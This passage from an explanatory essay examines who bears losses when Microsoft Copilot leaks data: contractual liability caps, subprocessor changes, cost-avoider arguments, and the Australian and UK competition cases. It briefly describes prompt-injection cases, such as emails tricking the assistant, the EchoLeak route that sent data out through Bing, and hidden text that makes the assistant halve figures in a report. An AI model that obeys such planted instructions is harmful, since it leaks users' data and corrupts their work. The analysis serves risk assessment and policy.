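Most business software contracts also limit the total amount the supplier has to pay, often to the fees the customer paid in the twelve months before the incident.

Suppose the building firm uses Google Workspace on the Business Standard plan, at $14 per person per month, and its contract contains that formula. For thirty people, the plan costs $5,040 a year, which is also the cap. A flaw in the assistant then exposes the names, addresses and invoices of 1,500 customers. The firm pays $12,000 to a specialist who works out what the attacker took, $10,000 to lawyers, $3,000 for letters and phone calls, and $5,000 in staff time. It also pays $20,000 to customers who lost money to forged invoices. The total is $50,000, and even if the firm proves that the platform broke the contract, it bears $44,960. Suing for the remaining $5,040 would probably cost more than it brought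 in.

The formula also bases the cap on how many people use the software, regardless of whose data they handle, which has an odd effect on small organizations with sensitive data. A clinic with ten employees on the same plan pays $1,680 a year. If it has 8,000 patients, its cap comes to 21 cents per patient, compared with $3.36 for each of the building firm's customers, although medical records can do far more harm than invoices for roof tiles.

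If a contract bases its liability cap only on the fees for the feature that failed, the cap for a free bundled assistant could be zero. In a submission to the UK's competition authority, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) pointed to Microsoft's list of licenses that include free access to Copilot Chat. A cap based on the fees for the whole subscription would better protect a customer.

Platforms have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that earns $14 a month per employee can't insure against everything that employee might type, and without a cap it would have to charge more or turn away customers such as the clinic. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit for data breaches. The building firm would do better to ask an insurer whether its policy covers a leak through an AI assistant, and what it excludes.

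The cap binds only the firm and the platform. A customer who lost money can still claim the full amount from the firm.

### When the model supplier changes

In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor for Copilot, which added a company to the chain that handles existing customers' data. Under the GDPR, a processor with general permission to use subprocessors must tell its customers before adding or replacing one and give them a chance to object. It also remains fully liable to them if the subprocessor fails to meet its data protection obligations. If Anthropic mishandled the building firm's data, the firm could therefore complain to Microsoft and wouldn't have to pursue Anthropic, with which it has no contract.

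Microsoft gave administrators a setting to exclude Anthropic's models. Customers often get less than that, and may have to cancel the service if they object to a new subprocessor. But a right to object does little for a bookkeeper who doesn't read the notices. He gets the default setting, which included Anthropic's models for a firm in Ohio but not for one in Manchester.

Suppose both firms use the same Anthropic model, and a stranger's email tricks it. The administrator in Manchester turned the model on, so she looks more responsible than her counterpart in Ohio, who never made a decision. But neither knew more than the other about how the model would behave inside Copilot. The regional default protected the Manchester firm better against unwanted change, and it would be perverse if it also made the firm easier to blame.

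Excluding a supplier may also carry risks. In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers had the least success against one of Anthropic's models. A customer that switched Anthropic off to have fewer companies handling its data might have got an assistant that was easier to trick. To weigh these risks, the customer would need to know which model Copilot uses for each task and how well each model resists injections in the finished product. Microsoft is much better placed to find that out, and a useful notice would include it.

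### Who should bear the loss?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires makers to pay for some of the harm that defective software does to individuals. The case for extending this to business customers rests on flaws such as EchoLeak, which Ravia says no customer could have prevented. Microsoft also receives reports from all its customers, so it can spot a pattern in what each customer would take for a single odd answer.

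Microsoft can also spread the cost of leaks across its customers. Suppose one firm in a thousand suffers a $50,000 leak each year. Sharing that loss equally would cost each firm $50 a year, or about 14 cents per employee per month in a firm of thirty. Most owners would pay that to avoid a small chance of losing $50,000. But careful firms would subsidize careless ones, and if Microsoft paid for every leak, a bookkeeper would have less reason to keep the rest of the staff out of the payroll folder.

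The main argument for leaving some losses with the customer is in Microsoft's own model: the customer decides who can open a file and what staff use the assistant for. Microsoft can't tell whether thirty people have access to a folder by mistake or because they all need it. SURF took a similar view of its members' responsibility, even though it had negotiated improvements for them.

A third view divides the loss according to who controls what. On a separate page about AI, Microsoft says that "security responsibilities generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, takes a related approach in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which aims to identify who is accountable across all the parties to an AI system. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also recommends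 the cloud model as a blueprint and would use it for privacy breaches and copyright infringement as well as security.

Splitting the loss is fairer than giving all of it to either side, but it lets platforms shift responsibility to customers without reducing the danger. Microsoft adds on the same page that an AI provider may offer a security control to the customer as a setting. If the customer is then responsible for that setting, the platform can reduce its own share of the loss by adding more settings, including ones that few administrators will find.

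The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" helps test these views. Under it, a loss falls on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Having a switch doesn't by itself make a party the cheapest cost avoider, since someone else may be able to prevent the same harm for much less.

The firm can usually prevent harm from an overshared payroll folder most easily. Its bookkeeper can correct the permissions in a few minutes, while Microsoft would have to guess what he wants. Microsoft could make his job easier by showing him which folders everyone can open, but he would still have to decide who should have access.

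Microsoft clearly answers for the route through which Bing passed stolen data to attackers. No customer could close that route, and a firm that gave up Copilot to avoid the danger would lose everything else the assistant does.

The two tests disagree about Outlook's tag for external senders, which helps Microsoft isolate outside text. Administrators can turn the tag on, so division by control makes the customer answer for leaving it off. But if 10,000 small firms each had to pay a consultant $100 to type the command, they would spend $1 million in total, and firms that never heard about the tag would stay exposed. Microsoft could change the default once and let customers who dislike the tag turn it off. Even with the cost of handling complaints, Microsoft would almost certainly be the cheaper avoider. Under the cheaper-avoider test, it should bear most of the loss when a small customer never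 touched the setting, and less when an administrator deliberately turned the protection off.

The test doesn't settle every case. If hidden text makes the assistant halve the figures in a Word report, Microsoft can't reliably detect the instructions, and the customer can catch the error only by checking every number. It may be impossible to say which of them could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Insurance or a fixed split of the loss would then be more sensible than a long argument about fault.

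But a court would start with the contract, and a liability cap can override any of these views. If Microsoft could prevent a $50,000 loss at the lowest cost but had to pay no more than $5,040, liability would give it too little incentive to do so. Its reputation and its largest customers might give it the remaining incentive.

### The Australian case over Copilot

In theory, a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, or at least refuse the assistant. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it hid from about 2.7 million home users the option to refuse the assistant.

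Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on October 31, 2024. The annual price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, a blog post and two emails gave existing subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the new price or cancel. A "Classic" plan offered the old features at the old price without Copilot, but subscribers could find it only by clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

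In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung separate the claim into three alleged misstatements: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that they had only two options. The ACCC is seeking compensation for subscribers as well as penalties. The maximum penalty for each breach is 50 million Australian dollars or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is higher. If the benefit can't be determined, the maximum is the higher of 50 million dollars and 30 percent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the relevant period.

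Microsoft admits in its filed defense that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned the Classic plan, according to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a law firm's analysis from July. Microsoft argues that the plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave, and that it had no duty to advertise it to everyone. The emails did tell subscribers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and in January 2025 Microsoft published a support article and another blog post that mentioned the Classic plans. Microsoft also says that delivering innovations as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model".

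Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments, because a court will ask what an ordinary reader would have understood from the emails. That seems right, since a subscription may well allow the supplier to add features, but this doesn't explain why a message about the customer's choices would omit the cheapest one. No court had ruled when Maddocks wrote its analysis.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026. It is examining whether Microsoft obscured the Classic plan there too (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

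The Australian case does not cover business subscriptions, so the building firm would get no refund if the ACCC won. A win might still make Microsoft more careful about how it presents new features to employers. The Classic plan is useful evidence in a negotiation because it shows that Microsoft could sell its office programs without Copilot, at a lower price, when it wanted to keep a customer.

### The UK's investigation of business software

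Employers have more to gain from a separate CMA investigation, which began on May 14, 2026. The CMA is deciding whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software. To have that status, a company must hold substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, among other things. The status would allow the CMA to impose rules on Microsoft without finding that it had broken the law.

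The CMA estimated in its opening document, *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's products for their work. Its description of the office suite included the Copilot features in Outlook, Word and Excel, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA left out products for home users.

On October 16, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft the status. It attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they try to switch (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). It also plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says that all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services. The final decision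 is due by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that Google supported the proposal. Google's main concern is what Microsoft charges customers to run Microsoft software on rival clouds. Google is hardly neutral on bundling, since it bundled Gemini with Workspace in much the same way.

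Small customers, including a parish council, also responded to the CMA's opening document (Adshead, 2026, *The £1,100 lock-in*). The CMA hired a research agency to ask Microsoft's customers how they choose software and whether they could switch (CMA, 2026, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*). Their answers should help to show whether switching is realistic for an organization that has years of files in Microsoft's formats, staff trained on its software and suppliers who send spreadsheets in those formats.

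### What the remedies would change for an employer

The status alone would not oblige Microsoft to change anything. The CMA would next have to consult on specific conduct requirements, which Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* describes as legal obligations tailored to one company. The CMA can impose them without proving past harm. It may choose not to impose them if Microsoft offers changes voluntarily. Voluntary changes would be faster but would give customers less to rely on if Microsoft later changed its mind.

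As a remedy for bundling, the EU accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams, its chat and meeting program, at a suitably lower price, and to let competing programs work better with its own. Microsoft applies the commitments worldwide, though the CMA notes that nobody can enforce them in the UK. They concern Teams, not Copilot, but they offer a model for selling an office suite without an assistant.

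Windows is also subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules on defaults and user choice for the largest platforms. Those rules may help explain why Microsoft exempts the European Economic Area from automatic installation of the Copilot app. Germany's competition authority found in 2024 that Microsoft has "paramount significance" across markets, partly because it uses cloud services and AI to connect its products. That finding allows the authority to prohibit certain conduct but does not itself require Microsoft to unbundle Copilot.

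The table shows what the possible remedies would mean for the building firm. The CMA raised the last three as ideas in May, before it had formed a view on whether any was needed.

| Remedy | What it would change for an employer | What it would leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and refunds in Australia | Perhaps clearer notices when a subscription changes | Prices and defaults in business plans |
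| An office suite without Copilot at a lower price | Refusing the assistant would save money | The terms for employers that keep Copilot |
| Neutral defaults and prompts | The firm would be less likely to get the assistant because nobody objected | The assistant's behavior once someone turns it on |
| Better access for competing assistants | The firm could choose an assistant that lets it write standing instructions | Prompt injection, and the risk of oversharing files |

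The lower price may matter most to small firms. At present, an administrator who turns Copilot Chat off loses its features but still pays the same for the subscription. But if the version without Copilot were only a few cents cheaper, almost nobody would choose it, so the CMA would have to judge the price difference as well as whether the plan exists.

Better access for competitors would give employers the widest choice, but it would also give another company access to the mailbox. If an email tricked the competing assistant and the data left through a Microsoft service, each supplier could blame the other. The employer would have two contracts to read and perhaps two liability caps. Before connecting such an assistant, it should ask both suppliers in writing who would investigate a leak and who would report it to the employer.

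The CMA's list of issues covers cloud licensing, technical integration, bundling and defaults, but not liability caps. The CMA can impose conduct requirements to secure fair dealing, which might in principle extend to a cap that leaves a clinic with 21 cents per patient. Customers who want the CMA to look at such caps will probably have to raise them, and the clinic's contract would be good evidence.
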